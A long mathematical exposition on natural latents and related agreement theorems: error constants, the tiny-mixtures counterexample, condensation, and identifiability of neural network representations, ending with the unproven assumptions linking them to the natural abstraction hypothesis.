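A contributor has extended the theorem to any finite number of observables, again with a Lean proof written mostly by an AI system. This version covers strong redundancy, weak redundancy and every case in between, and its constant depends on the number of observables.

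### What a constant of 96 allows

A constant latent has a total error of I(X1;X2), so the theorem is informative only if some latent has a total stochastic error below I(X1;X2)/C. When C is 96, this limit is about 1% of the information the observables share. For the noisy copy with q = 0.11, the limit is 0.005 bits, but the best stochastic latent has a total error of 0.275 bits.

Carol's coin is a more favorable case. Its bias has no mediation error and two redundancy errors of about 0.5 bits, so the total is 1 bit. In the normal approximation, when every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, n flips give

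I(bias;X1) ≈ ½ log₂[n/(2πe)] + log₂ e

For n = 1,000 this is 4.38 bits. Since the bias is an exact mediator, subtracting its redundancy error gives I(X1;X2) ≈ 3.88 bits. The theorem with C = 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, but a constant latent already has a total error of about 3.88 bits.

Longer batches barely help, because each doubling of the number of flips adds only half a bit to the information the batches share, while the redundancy errors stay at half a bit each. Carol would need batches of more than 10⁵⁸ flips for the theorem to be informative. If C were 2, which is close to the lowest value still possible, batches of 1,000 flips would be enough.

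The coin has a reasonably good deterministic latent, and we can find it without the theorem. We divide the range of possible frequencies into ten equal intervals and let Λ be the interval that contains the proportion of heads in the first batch. The first batch determines Λ, so H(Λ|X1) = 0. The proportion in the second batch usually falls in the same interval, so it leaves Λ uncertain only near the nine boundaries. The boundary at 1/2 adds 0.058 bits of uncertainty, as it did for the median, and the others add somewhat less because the proportion of heads varies less between batches there. The total is about 0.44 bits.

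Since Λ is a function of X1, the mediation error is what remains of the shared information after we subtract the part that Λ captures:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1;X2) − [ H(Λ) − H(Λ|X2) ] ≈ 3.88 − (3.32 − 0.44) = 1.00 bits

The total is 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for the exact bias. Rounding therefore adds less than half a bit here, which is much closer to what Lorell expects the true constant to be than to 96. By Theorem 1, any mediator Bob uses determines Carol's interval to within 0.44 bits, out of 3.32.

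The theorem shows that as stochastic errors shrink to zero, the best deterministic errors must too, at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of the table. For any particular system, it is still better to construct a deterministic latent and calculate its errors. One contributor to the later improvements enjoyed the problem but doubted that it matters much to the wider research on natural abstractions.

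### Holding the mediation error fixed

The theorem limits only the sum of the errors, so F may explain less of the correlation than Λ does and make up for it with better redundancy. One contributor wanted a stronger version in which F explains the correlation at least as well as Λ and has redundancy errors at most a fixed multiple of Λ's. A commenter then posted a counterexample by Claude Opus 5 that again uses the noisy copy.

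Let Λ be a copy of X1 with probability t, and a blank otherwise, with an independent random draw deciding which. When Λ is blank it explains nothing, and when it is a copy it explains everything. Its errors are

I(X1;X2|Λ) = (1−t)(1−h(q))

I(Λ;X1|X2) = t h(q)

I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0

A constant is no longer an acceptable F, because its mediation error is 1 − h(q), slightly more than Λ's. Every other function of the two bits has redundancy errors that total at least h(q). The four combinations of bits can be arranged in a square so that neighbors share one bit. If F differs between two neighbors, someone who knows only the shared bit is unsure of F, which adds h(q)/2 to the total. A function that isn't constant must change value at least twice around the square, because it has to return to its starting value.

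The best acceptable F therefore has 1/t times the redundancy error of Λ, and we can make this ratio as large as we like by choosing a small enough t. With q = 0.1 and t = 0.01, Λ has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. The constant exceeds the mediation limit by 0.005 bits, and the next candidate, a copy of X1, has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits. The same example is not a problem for the sum version, where the totals for Λ and the constant are 0.530 and 0.531 bits.

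The stronger version fails because a stochastic latent can switch at random between two deterministic ones and achieve any mixture of their errors, while a function of the observables has to be one or the other. This counterexample disappears if F may exceed the mediation error of Λ by a fixed amount η. The constant function then becomes acceptable once t is below η/I(X1;X2), so the ratio in this example can't exceed I(X1;X2)/η. The contributor accepted that the strict version is false and began work on a weaker one.

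## When the two agents' predictions differ slightly

The translation theorems allow for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probability to every combination of observables. Two people, or two networks trained on different data, would nearly agree at best. A reader of the 2025 paper pointed out that a theorem covering near-agreement would be useful because it would show that if a superintelligence predicted some part of the world only a little better than people do, people's concepts for that part would still map onto some of its own. Wentworth and Lorell agreed, and they expect the gap to matter even when two agents start out agreeing and one then learns something new.

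### Two strings that might be identical

An invented example shows what goes wrong. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 1,000 bits each. Alice believes that all 2,000 bits are independent fair coin flips. Bob agrees, except that he gives a 1% chance that X2 is a copy of X1. The total variation distance between their predictions is 0.01, so the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most one percentage point.

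Alice has no correlation to explain, so her natural latent is a constant. Bob's latent has to explain the copies. It equals the shared string if the two strings are identical, and "none" otherwise. Its entropy is

H(ΛB) = h(0.01) + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 10.08 bits

Bob's latent has a mediation error of practically zero. Each of its redundancy errors is h(0.01), or about 0.08 bits, because someone who sees one string doesn't know whether the other is a copy. If Alice's and Bob's predictions agreed exactly, Theorem 1 would make Bob's latent a function of Alice's to within 0.16 bits. But their predictions differ slightly, and Alice's latent is a constant, so it provides none of the 10.08 bits in Bob's latent.

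Theorem 1 itself still holds. It concerns a single distribution, so we have to apply it to Bob's, where Alice's constant leaves everything the strings share unexplained. That is 10 − 0.08 = 9.92 bits, and the bound becomes

H(ΛB|ΛA) ≤ 9.92 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 10.08 bits

The bound is exactly right, but it only repeats the entropy of Bob's latent.

The size of the KL divergence depends on its direction. From Alice's distribution to Bob's, it is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits per row. This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a row using Bob's predictions if Alice is right. From Bob's distribution to Alice's, it is 9.92 bits per row. If Bob is right, one row in a hundred contains a copy, and encoding each such row using Alice's predictions takes about 993 extra bits.

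The larger figure is the relevant one because Bob's latent gets nearly all its entropy from rows that only he expects. If Alice's latent is an exact mediator under her own predictions, the factorization transfer lemma in the appendix to Wentworth and Lorell's paper implies that its mediation error under Bob's predictions is at most D(Bob‖Alice). A small divergence in this direction would therefore be enough to restore the translation.

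It is not enough for Alice's latent to mediate approximately. Suppose she now gives the strings a one-in-a-million chance of being identical. Under her predictions, the constant has a mediation error of 0.001 bits. D(Bob‖Alice) falls from 9.92 bits to 0.12, and D(Alice‖Bob) is still about 0.015. The two agents now nearly agree by all three measures, but Alice's constant still gives no information about Bob's 10.08 bits. A mediation error is an average, so it can be small even if the latent fails badly in very rare cases. Alice's latent fails by about 1,000 bits once in a million rows, and Bob thinks such rows are 10,000 times as common as she does.

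The damage is also rare, even if Bob is right. Someone who always guesses "none" for his latent is correct in 99% of rows.

### The tiny-mixtures counterexample

In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell published a more extreme case in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. A channel takes a million bits as its input, X1, and produces a million bits as its output, X2. Under a distribution P0, the channel works perfectly and X2 = X1. Under Q0, it is broken and the output is independent of the input. The two agents hold the mixtures

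P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P0 + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q0

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰ P0 + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q0

So the first agent is almost certain that the channel works, and the second is almost certain that it is broken. For a typical pair of strings under P, the probabilities under P and Q differ by a factor of about 2⁵⁰, so D(P‖Q) is about 50 bits. D(Q‖P) is about 50 bits for the same reason.

Under P, the input X1 is a very good natural latent. It mediates exactly, and its only error is the uncertainty about the input that remains after seeing the output, which is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, or roughly a billionth of a bit. Under Q, a constant is equally good, because its only error is the information that X1 and X2 share, which is also about a billionth of a bit. But X1 contains a million bits of information about the observables, while the constant contains none.

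With N bits in place of a million and a mixing probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the errors are about N/2ᴹ, the divergence is about M bits, and the latents differ by N bits. (The post's general formula gives the divergence as 2⁻ᴹ, apparently by mistake, since its own calculation gives M.) If N and M are large and 2ᴹ is much larger than N, the errors can be as small as we like while the difference between the latents is exponentially larger than the divergence. This rules out the bound proportional to the divergence that Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for.

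The agents in this example are not close, though. A divergence of 50 bits is small only compared with a million, and the total variation distance between P and Q is almost 1. One commenter argued that such agents live in very different worlds, and that two agents trained on slightly different data probably would not differ in this way. Another doubted that robustness is desirable here. For example, a short paper reporting a decisive experiment could settle a dispute between two theories of the brain, and researchers who read it should change their concepts a lot.

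These replies are persuasive for the million-bit channel but less so for the 1,000-bit strings, where Alice and Bob do nearly agree and differ only about a rare event.

### When a small disagreement does no harm

Wentworth and Lorell considered replacing KL divergence with another measure of closeness, but they were reluctant to lose KL divergence's connections to information theory and thermodynamics. Total variation distance already gives a usable condition. If the distance is ε and the observables have m possible values, each error increases by at most 2h(ε) + ε log₂ m, by Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's bound. For the 1,000-bit strings with ε = 0.01, the bound is 10.16 bits, close to the actual increase of 9.92 bits. For the shoes, m is only 8, so the increase is at most 0.19 bits at the same ε.

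A slight disagreement is therefore harmless if both ε and the observables are small. If each observable has a million bits, the bound is useful only if ε is well below one in a million.

A small disagreement about the strength of a correlation can also be harmless. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) studies pairs of normally distributed observables with correlation ρ. An exact mediator for such a pair can have stochastic redundancy errors as low as ½ log₂(1 + ρ) for each observable. This is 0.463 bits for an agent who believes ρ is 0.90 and 0.467 bits for one who believes it is 0.91. According to the post, its methods cannot handle cases like the tiny mixtures, where a distribution is close to one that splits into separate blocks.

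### Choosing a latent that both agents can use

An agent may have several natural latents that are about equally good, so Wentworth and Lorell's second idea was to choose one that is more robust to a change of distribution. They tried the construction from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, in which each agent redraws every observable given the others. Under Q, the redrawn strings are almost always noise, but each has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of being a copy of the other original string. Under P, each is almost always such a copy. The agents still disagree about how much information their latents usually contain, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what any particular value of the latent implies about the channel.

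In July 2024 they added a general bound for n observables:

E[ D( P(X'|X) ‖ Q(X'|X) ) ] ≤ n D(P‖Q)

The average is over observables X drawn from P, and X' is the full list of redrawn values. The redraws are independent given X, so the left side is a sum of n terms, one for each observable. Each term is the part of D(P‖Q) that comes from predicting one observable given the rest, so it cannot exceed D(P‖Q). For the channel, the limit is 2 × 50 = 100 bits. In the second version of the 1,000-bit example, with Bob's predictions as P, the limit is 0.24 bits.

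Wentworth and Lorell called this bound mediocre because of the factor n. It also guarantees less than Theorem 1, because it compares only the agents' rules for drawing a latent from the observables. Each draw contains fresh noise, so one agent's value doesn't determine the other's.

Their third idea was to assume a single true distribution for the environment and have both agents look for latents that are natural over it. This gives the agents a common distribution again, but neither can observe it directly.

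### Latents that stay natural as the weights change

A later post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024), begins with the question of what makes the redness of a red marker the same as the redness of a red car. Redness seems to be a natural latent over the parts of each object.

The marker and the car correspond to distributions P1 and P2 over the same observables. In general there are k such components, and their mixture is

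P(x) = α1 P1(x) + … + αk Pk(x)

where the weights αj add up to 1. A fixed rule P(λ|x) specifies how the latent depends on the observables, and it stays the same when the weights change. The theorem's claim is that a latent that stays approximately natural as the weights change is approximately natural in each component.

A commenter illustrated this with a trading firm that averages several models of stock prices. Suppose a latent called "market factors" explains the correlations between stocks, and either half of the stocks is enough to estimate it. If both remain true however the firm weights its models, then every model takes market factors into account. If an intern's model produces random prices and the firm gives it more weight, the two halves no longer lead to the same estimate.

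The post considers two definitions of robustness, but its proof of the full claim works only for the first. Under that definition, the errors are at most ε for every choice of weights, including one that gives all the weight to a single component. This case completes the proof.

The second definition asks for much less. The errors need to be at most ε at only one set of weights, as long as small changes in the weights leave them unchanged to first order. For redundancy, the first condition is sufficient. A prediction of the latent made specifically for component j is at least as good, on rows from that component, as a prediction made for the whole mixture. So if εj is the redundancy error in component j,

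ε ≥ α1 ε1 + … + αk εk

and therefore εj ≤ ε/αj. A component with half the weight can have at most twice the mixture's error. With tiny weights the limit is very loose. When the latent is the channel's input, the error under P is about 2⁻³⁰ bits and the weight of Q0 is 2⁻⁵⁰, so the limit for Q0 is about a million bits. The actual error is also a million bits, because a broken channel's output reveals nothing about its input.

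For mediation, the second version is false. The published proof uses Jensen's inequality but averages over one component where it should average over another. In a simple counterexample, X1 is a fair bit, and X2 always equals X1 in the first component and always differs from it in the second. An equal mixture of the two components makes X1 and X2 independent, so a constant latent has zero mediation error. If the first component has weight w, the constant's mediation error is 1 − h(w), which has zero slope at w = 1/2, as the theorem requires. But within each component, the error is 1 bit.

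Checking a few more weights repairs the exact case. With two components, mediation means that

P(λ) P(x1,x2,λ) = P(x1,λ) P(x2,λ)

for all values of the variables. Both sides are at most quadratic in w, and two such expressions that are equal at three different weights are equal at every weight. Exact mediation at three different weights therefore implies exact mediation in both components. Approximate mediation still needs the first definition, or some new argument.

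That first definition is enough to help Alice. Suppose her predictions and Bob's are mixtures of the same components with different weights. Suppose also that her latent's errors, with redundancy measured in the deterministic way, are at most ε for every choice of weights. Her latent is then also natural under Bob's predictions. By Theorem 1, applied to his distribution, it is within 2ε bits of being a function of any exact mediator he uses.

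In the 1,000-bit example, Alice could replace her constant with Bob's latent, "the shared string, or none". If the weight on identical strings is w, this latent has practically no mediation error, and its redundancy errors are h(w), which never exceeds 1 bit. At Bob's weight of 0.01, any mediator that is exact under his predictions determines the latent to within 0.16 bits. Alice can easily use it, because she expects its value to be "none" in practically every row. Her constant is not robust, because its mediation error rises to 1,000 bits as w approaches 1.

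A commenter on the tiny-mixtures post had suggested that realistic agents would do something similar. They would find a latent for each hypothesis and keep track of which hypothesis is likely to be true, rather than look for one latent over a blend of incompatible hypotheses. A latent that combines the true hypothesis with that hypothesis's own latent has a mediation error equal to the weighted average of the individual latents' mediation errors. Its redundancy errors exceed the corresponding weighted averages by at most 1 bit for two hypotheses, or log₂ k bits for k hypotheses. This increase is small if the latents contain thousands of bits, but serious if they contain only two or three.

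The definition of a natural latent gives Alice no reason to prefer the robust one, since the constant is just as natural under her own predictions. Wentworth and Lorell considered adding robustness to the definition. Alice would then have to know which components to test, and she would have no reason to include the case where the strings are identical if it had never occurred to her.

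## Agreement theorems that start from other assumptions

The translation theorems compare one of Alice's latents with Bob's whole model. But a mind has many concepts, which apply to different parts of its surroundings. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation compares two collections of latents and shows when their parts match. Machine-learning researchers have separately studied when two trained networks must learn the same internal representation, a question they call identifiability.

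### A latent for every set of observables

Eisenstat starts with observables X1 to Xn and gives an agent one latent Λ(S) for every nonempty set S of them. S is the latent's scope, the observables it helps to explain. Three observables give seven scopes, and most of the latents can be constants. For each observable, the latents whose scopes include it need only determine it exactly when taken together.

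The blog post *elementary condensation* gives an example with three words. A fair coin flip determines their topic, animals or tools, and each word is then a random choice between two options for that topic (cat or dog, hammer or saw). A sensible model has a one-bit latent for the topic, whose scope is all three words, and a one-bit latent for each word that records which of the two options it is.

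Eisenstat scores a model by how much someone must read to answer a question about a set T of observables. The reader takes every latent whose scope overlaps T. Each latent costs only the bits that latents with wider scopes have not already supplied, where a scope is wider than S if it contains all of S and something more. The total is the conditioned score:

score(T) = Σ H( Λ(S) | all latents with scopes wider than S )

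The sum covers every S that overlaps T. In bits:

| Question about | Entropy of those words | Topic's scope is all three words | Topic's scope is words 2 and 3 | No latent for the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| words 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| words 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| all three words | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If the topic's scope excludes word 1, the model has to store that word in full, so anyone who asks about words 1 and 2 reads the topic twice.

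The score is at least H(XT), the entropy of the observables in T. The latents that overlap T determine XT, so their joint entropy is at least H(XT). The score is at least this joint entropy because it conditions each latent on only some of the others. The post *relating almost perfect condensation conditions* splits any excess over H(XT) into two nonnegative parts: the dependence between latents that the wider latents don't explain, and the uncertainty about the latents that remains once the observables in T are known. The extra bits in the table all belong to the first part.

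A condensation is perfect if every score equals its lower bound. Eisenstat proved that this happens exactly when each observable in a latent's scope determines that latent on its own and the latents form a Bayes net in which arrows run only from wider scopes to narrower ones. With two observables, a perfect condensation exists if and only if an exact natural latent does.

With three or more observables, condensation can succeed where a single natural latent fails. Suppose it rains on each of three days independently with probability one half. One diary records the weather on Monday and Tuesday, another on Tuesday and Wednesday, and a third on Monday and Wednesday. No fact appears in all three diaries, so the only redund is a constant, which explains none of the correlation between them. A perfect condensation still exists. It has one latent for each day, and the scope of each latent is the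 two diaries that record that day's weather.

### When two condensations match

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. Eisenstat's agreement theorem implies that Alice's latent for a scope S is a function of Bob's latents for S and all wider scopes, and the same holds with Alice and Bob swapped.

We can prove this by repeating the argument for Theorem 1. For example, X1 and X2 each determine Alice's latent for observables 1, 2 and 3. Bob's latents that cover observable 1 determine X1, and those that cover observable 2 determine X2. Under the Bayes-net condition, these two groups are independent given the latents that belong to both. Since each group determines Alice's latent, it must be a function of the latents they share, which are the ones that cover both observables 1 and 2. Repeating the step with X3 shows that Alice's latent is a function of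 only those of Bob's latents that cover all three observables.

The theorem matches each latent only when it is combined with the wider ones. In the example of the three words, Alice's latent for word 1 might record which of the topic's two words it is, while Bob's records the word itself. Both models are perfect, because Bob's latent also takes one bit given the topic. But recovering "hammer" from Alice's latent for word 1 also requires her latent for the topic.

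The same argument covers approximate cases. If S contains k observables, then

H( ΛA(S) | Bob's latents covering S ) ≤ Σ H( ΛA(S) | Xi ) + (k − 1) δ

The sum runs over the observables in S, and δ is the largest amount by which Bob's latents violate the independence used in a single step. This bound is useless if one observable reveals little about the latent. Eisenstat's approximate theorem is more flexible because it allows groups of observables in place of single ones. Bob's relevant latents are then those whose scopes overlap every chosen group, which is a slightly larger collection than those whose scopes cover all of S.

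A clustering problem shows why this matters. The data are 36 points in the plane, in four clusters that form two groups. Clusters in the same group have nearby centers, and all four clusters have roughly the same shape, which is round or slants one way or the other. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on questions about the first point but poorly on questions about the last, because the answer depends on every point before it. A generative network that turns one random vector into all 36 points scores well only on the question about all of them. A model with a latent for each cluster's center, one for each group's center and one for the shared shape scores well on most questions, though not perfectly, because a few points do not determine a center exactly.

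Suppose any three points of a cluster locate its center fairly well. We can then use trios of points in the approximate theorem. A scope overlaps every trio only if it leaves out at most two of the cluster's points. Alice's latent for the center is therefore nearly a function of those of Bob's latents with such scopes. This holds even if Bob has assigned an outlying point to the wrong cluster. Each trio adds error, and ruling out more of Bob's other latents can take more trios, so the bound tends to weaken as his model grows.

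### How condensation relates to natural latents

Any natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error. For two observables, let Λ have both as its scope, and let a copy of each observable be the latent for that observable alone. Then

score(1) = H(Λ) + H(X1|Λ) = H(X1) + H(Λ|X1)

score(1,2) = H(Λ) + H(X1|Λ) + H(X2|Λ) = H(X1,X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ|X1,X2)

If the mediation error and both redundancy errors are at most ε, the excess is at most ε in the first line and 2ε in the second.

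In the other direction, one condensation yields many natural latents, though usually only weakly redundant ones. For any group of observables, we combine all the latents whose scopes include at least two of them. If we leave out one observable, each of these latents still has another member of the group in its scope, so the remaining observables nearly determine the combination. In the diary example, the combination is the weather on all three days, and any two diaries contain it. A strongly redundant natural latent requires that almost no information be shared by only part of the group.

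The theorem that two natural latents determine each other is a special case of condensation's agreement theorem. If each agent's natural latent has all the observables as its scope, no scope is wider, so each latent must be a function of the other. Theorem 1 is more general in one respect, because it only requires Bob's latent to be a mediator, while the agreement theorem for perfect condensations requires both agents to have organized their latents well.

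Condensation has the advantage of covering many concepts at once and matching their scopes as well as their content. But Alice and Bob still need the same agreement about the observables as in the translation theorems, and each latent must be recoverable from a few observables. Some data allow only a looser match. For example, Alice might summarize a random walk of 1,000 steps, each +1 or −1, by its position at step 500 and at points within each half, while Bob chooses slightly different points. If he records the positions at steps 490 and 510, he can predict the position at step 500 with a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 22 without them. A few of his latents nearly determine each of hers, but there is no one-to-one correspondence because no particular set of points stands out in the walk. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, real concepts are more discrete than this.

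*elementary condensation* reports first measurements of the score on features extracted from language models. One method was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features that are rarely active. On artificial data with seven hidden concepts, its features came 86% of the way to the best possible score. On random 12-token windows of web text, no method improved on storing each token separately by more than about 0.1 bits. The post attributes this to using positions as the observables, a poor choice because nothing in such windows is tied to particular positions. The experiments did not test whether two models with good scores find the same concepts.

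### When training determines a representation

Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. Neural networks trivially fail this test, because reordering a network's neurons changes its parameters but not what it computes. The more useful question is whether the data determine, up to some simple transformation, the network's representation, which is the list of numbers it uses to encode an input.

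In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) separate two properties that earlier work often treated as one. Statistical identifiability means that every training run that reaches the optimum produces the same representation. Structural identifiability means that the representation also matches hidden factors that produced the data. The first property doesn't guarantee the second, since every such run could produce the same representation even if it matched nothing in the world.

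The main result for next-token predictors goes back to *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020). It applies to models whose last step has the form

p(y|x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y') )

where the sum is over all possible outputs y'. In a language model, x is the text so far, f(x) is the last-layer representation, a list of M numbers, and g(y) is a list of M numbers for each possible next token. Many image classifiers have this form too.

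The theorem also requires a diversity condition. Given a reference input x0 and a reference output y0, there must be M inputs for which the differences f(x) − f(x0) are linearly independent, and M outputs for which the differences g(y) − g(y0) are linearly independent. This requires more than M possible outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers the condition easy to satisfy, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

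If two models of this form assign the same probability to every output for every input, and one of them satisfies diversity, then f(x) = A f'(x) for some invertible matrix A. To see why, take the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, which removes the sum:

log [ p(y|x) / p(y0|x) ] = f(x) · ( g(y) − g(y0) )

The left side is the same for both models. M suitable outputs give M linear equations, which we can solve for f(x) in terms of f'(x).

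In terms of the translation theorems, let X1 be the input and X2 the output. Then f(X1) is a mediator, because the model's prediction of X2 depends on X1 only through f(X1). It usually isn't a natural latent, since one can infer little about it from a single next token. The two networks agree anyway because their form excludes the mediators that caused trouble for Alice and Bob. A representation has to be a function of the input, which rules out a hidden coin. By the equations above, it also contains nothing beyond the model's predictions, which rules out a memorized copy of the input. But the result is less informative about concepts, because the last layer is just the predictions in another form.

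The matrix A can also mix the numbers in a representation freely, just as a gear's speed and temperature can be mixed. Linear identifiability therefore doesn't support the claim that minds share a discrete set of concepts.

Contrastive learners are networks that learn to recognize when two inputs are altered versions of the same original. Zimmermann and colleagues proved in 2021 that training such a network with a common objective called InfoNCE determines its representation up to rotations, reflections and shifts. Their proof assumes that the alterations are isotropic, meaning roughly that they change the hidden factors equally in every direction. Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can check this assumption without already knowing the factors.

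### Nearly equal predictions

Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee the linear result.

Suppose two networks each represent four classes in two dimensions. The first places cats at the north of a circle, dogs at the east, trucks at the south and ships at the west. The second exchanges dogs and trucks. Every linear map keeps opposite points opposite, but cats are opposite trucks in the first network and opposite dogs in the second, so no linear map connects the two. For each class y, let g(y) have length ρ and point toward that class's images. At ρ = 5, both networks give the right class a probability of 98.7%, and the KL divergence between their predictions is 0.048 bits. At ρ = 10, it is 0.0007 bits, although the representations are unchanged. The arrangement affects only the tiny probabilities of the wrong answers, which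 contribute very little to KL divergence.

When Nielsen and colleagues simulated a construction of this kind, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear functions of each other, never exceeded 0.001. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the best possible training loss and still have quite different representations.

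Something similar happened with networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network with two-dimensional representations, trucks lay between automobiles and ships. In a retrained copy, they lay between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the networks' predictions were not nearly the same: the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Two dimensions are also very few for representing ten classes.

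Nielsen and colleagues then defined another distance between predictions, the log-likelihood variance distance. It compares rescaled log-probabilities across inputs and outputs, giving unlikely outputs as much weight as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, and conditions somewhat stronger than diversity hold, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1, where M is the dimension of the representation. For a representation of 1,000 numbers, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to apply, even with M = 2.

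These results concern only the last layer. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers, on the assumption that training already determines the network's final outputs. If the remaining layers stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, then two optimally trained networks' representations at the earlier layer agree, up to a rotation, reflection and shift, to within

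ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where c and Δ do not depend on the network. The square root is 0.14 when L is 0.01 and 0.46 when L is 0.1, so the later layers have to preserve distances very well. A classifier that gradually erases the differences between photographs of cats doesn't do this. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, though they note that many common training techniques push networks toward it.

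Independent component analysis can reduce the mixing that remains. It looks for directions in which the numbers vary as independently as possible. When it succeeds, only the order and signs of the numbers remain undetermined, which is close to the discrete set that the hypothesis needs. Matching these directions to factors in the world requires a further assumption about how the world generates the data.

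### The approaches compared

| | What the learners share | Further conditions | Conclusion | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latents (Wentworth and Lorell) | the joint probabilities of X1 and X2 | Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator | Alice's latent is a function of Bob's | conditional entropy, in bits |
| Condensation (Eisenstat) | the joint probabilities of X1 to Xn | both agents' scores are close to their minimum | Alice's latent for a scope is a function of Bob's for about that scope and wider ones | conditional entropy, in bits |
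| Linear identifiability | the probability of every output given every input, and the form of the last step | diversity | last-layer representations are linear functions of each other | none, because the result is exact |
| Nearly equal predictions (Nielsen and colleagues) | nearly the same log-probabilities, and the form of the last step | a stronger version of diversity | last-layer representations are nearly linear functions of each other | dissimilarity from 0 to 1 |
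| Earlier layers (Nelson and colleagues) | the outputs of the whole network | later layers nearly preserve distances | representations agree up to rotation, reflection and shift | largest distance between matched representations |

The guarantees also differ in how easy they are to use. If two networks' representations are linear functions of each other, a researcher can find the matrix that maps one to the other by running both networks on the same inputs and fitting a regression. The natural latent and condensation theorems cover agents of any design, but the translation they guarantee may be too complicated to find.

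## From "can be computed from" to "is used by": the unproven steps

The translation theorems describe what someone could compute from Bob's latent, while the natural abstraction hypothesis is about the concepts Bob learns and uses. Getting from the theorems to the hypothesis requires at least seven bridging assumptions. The table lists each one with the numbered claims that depend on it.

| Bridging assumption | Claims that need it | Status |
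|---|---|---|
| Shared predictions: the agents give the observables the same probabilities | common stock (5), human use (8), machine use (9) | Real agents agree only roughly, and a small disagreement can ruin the guarantee |
| Shared split: the agents divide the data into the same observables | redundancy (3), common stock (5), discreteness (6) | A premise of the theorems; researchers dispute whether the physical world supplies it |
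| Mediating variables: something inside each agent makes the observables independent | common stock (5), machine use (9) | True of some whole layers of a network, usually false of single features |
| Existence: everyday concepts correspond to natural latents with small errors | redundancy (3), formalization (4), human use (8) | Calculations exist only for simple models |
| Use: agents represent the latent itself, instead of merely holding enough information to compute it | common stock (5), machine use (9), cheapness (10) | An informal argument, and a theorem that assumes minimal memories |
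| Feasible translation: the function from one latent to the other is cheap to find and run | learnability (7), cheapness (10) | Outside the scope of the theorems |
| Words: human words denote natural latents | human use (8) | An open empirical question |

### Existence for everyday concepts

In the main example of *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, Alice and Bob watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners, and each sees only one feed. The concept they would like to share is what is in the room. The post's calculation simplifies each feed to one normally distributed number, with correlation ρ between the two. Every latent then has at least one error, either in mediation or in the weaker, stochastic form of redundancy, as large as

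½ log₂[ (1+ρ)² / (1+2ρ) ]

This is 0.18 bits when ρ is 0.9 and approaches 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1. For comparison, the feeds share 1.2 bits of information at ρ = 0.9 and 2.8 bits at ρ = 0.99. Two observers whose views overlap strongly can therefore have a good approximate natural latent, but not a perfect one unless their views are identical.

A real room has furniture, people and lighting, and nobody knows whether the errors for a concept like "chair" are similarly small. Neither this post nor Wentworth and Lorell's paper calculates these errors for any everyday concept.

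### Containing a concept without having it

Even if a good natural latent exists, Bob may still use X1 itself as his latent, as he did in the proof of Theorem 2. In the shoe example, this means he keeps a complete record of the left shoe. Alice's latent, the size, is a function of that record, so the theorem holds. But Bob has formed no concept of size. To predict the right shoe, he looks up the left one in a table with eight rows, one for each combination of size and scuff. The two rows for size 40 contain the same predictions, but nothing in his table connects them.

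A camera's memory card also satisfies the guarantee, because raw data determine everything anyone could compute from them. Nor can the theorem locate a concept inside a neural network. If a late layer determines Alice's latent, so does every earlier layer, including the input, because each layer is a function of the one before.

If each shoe had 100 irrelevant yes-or-no details instead of a single scuff, Bob's table would need 4 × 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 5 × 10³⁰. Alice would still need only four, because she reduces the shoe to its size first. Bob also couldn't learn his table from experience, since he would never see most of the shoes in it. A limit on memory or data therefore rules out Bob's approach, but it is harder to tell whether such limits also rule out every other alternative to Alice's concept.

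### The argument from bandwidth and robustness

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to think that systems often use natural latents. The natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel should tend to represent it there. It is also the largest redund, so a system whose reasoning has to withstand the loss of any single input should tend to keep track of it. They say "we should intuitively expect" both, but they don't prove either.

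The shoe example shows what the bandwidth argument requires. Suppose one part of Bob sees the left shoe and sends a message to another part, which has to predict the right shoe. If he has exactly four possible messages, the best he can do is send the size, in some code. The four sizes use all four messages, leaving none for the scuff.

With eight messages, he can send the scuff as well, and has no reason to leave it out. With only two, the best he can do is divide the four sizes into two pairs and report which pair the shoe belongs to. The three ways to do this are equally useful for prediction. If one agent reports whether the size is above 39 and another reports whether it is even, neither message gives any information about the other. In this example, a bandwidth limit makes the two agents converge only if the number of messages it allows matches the number of values the natural latent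 can take.

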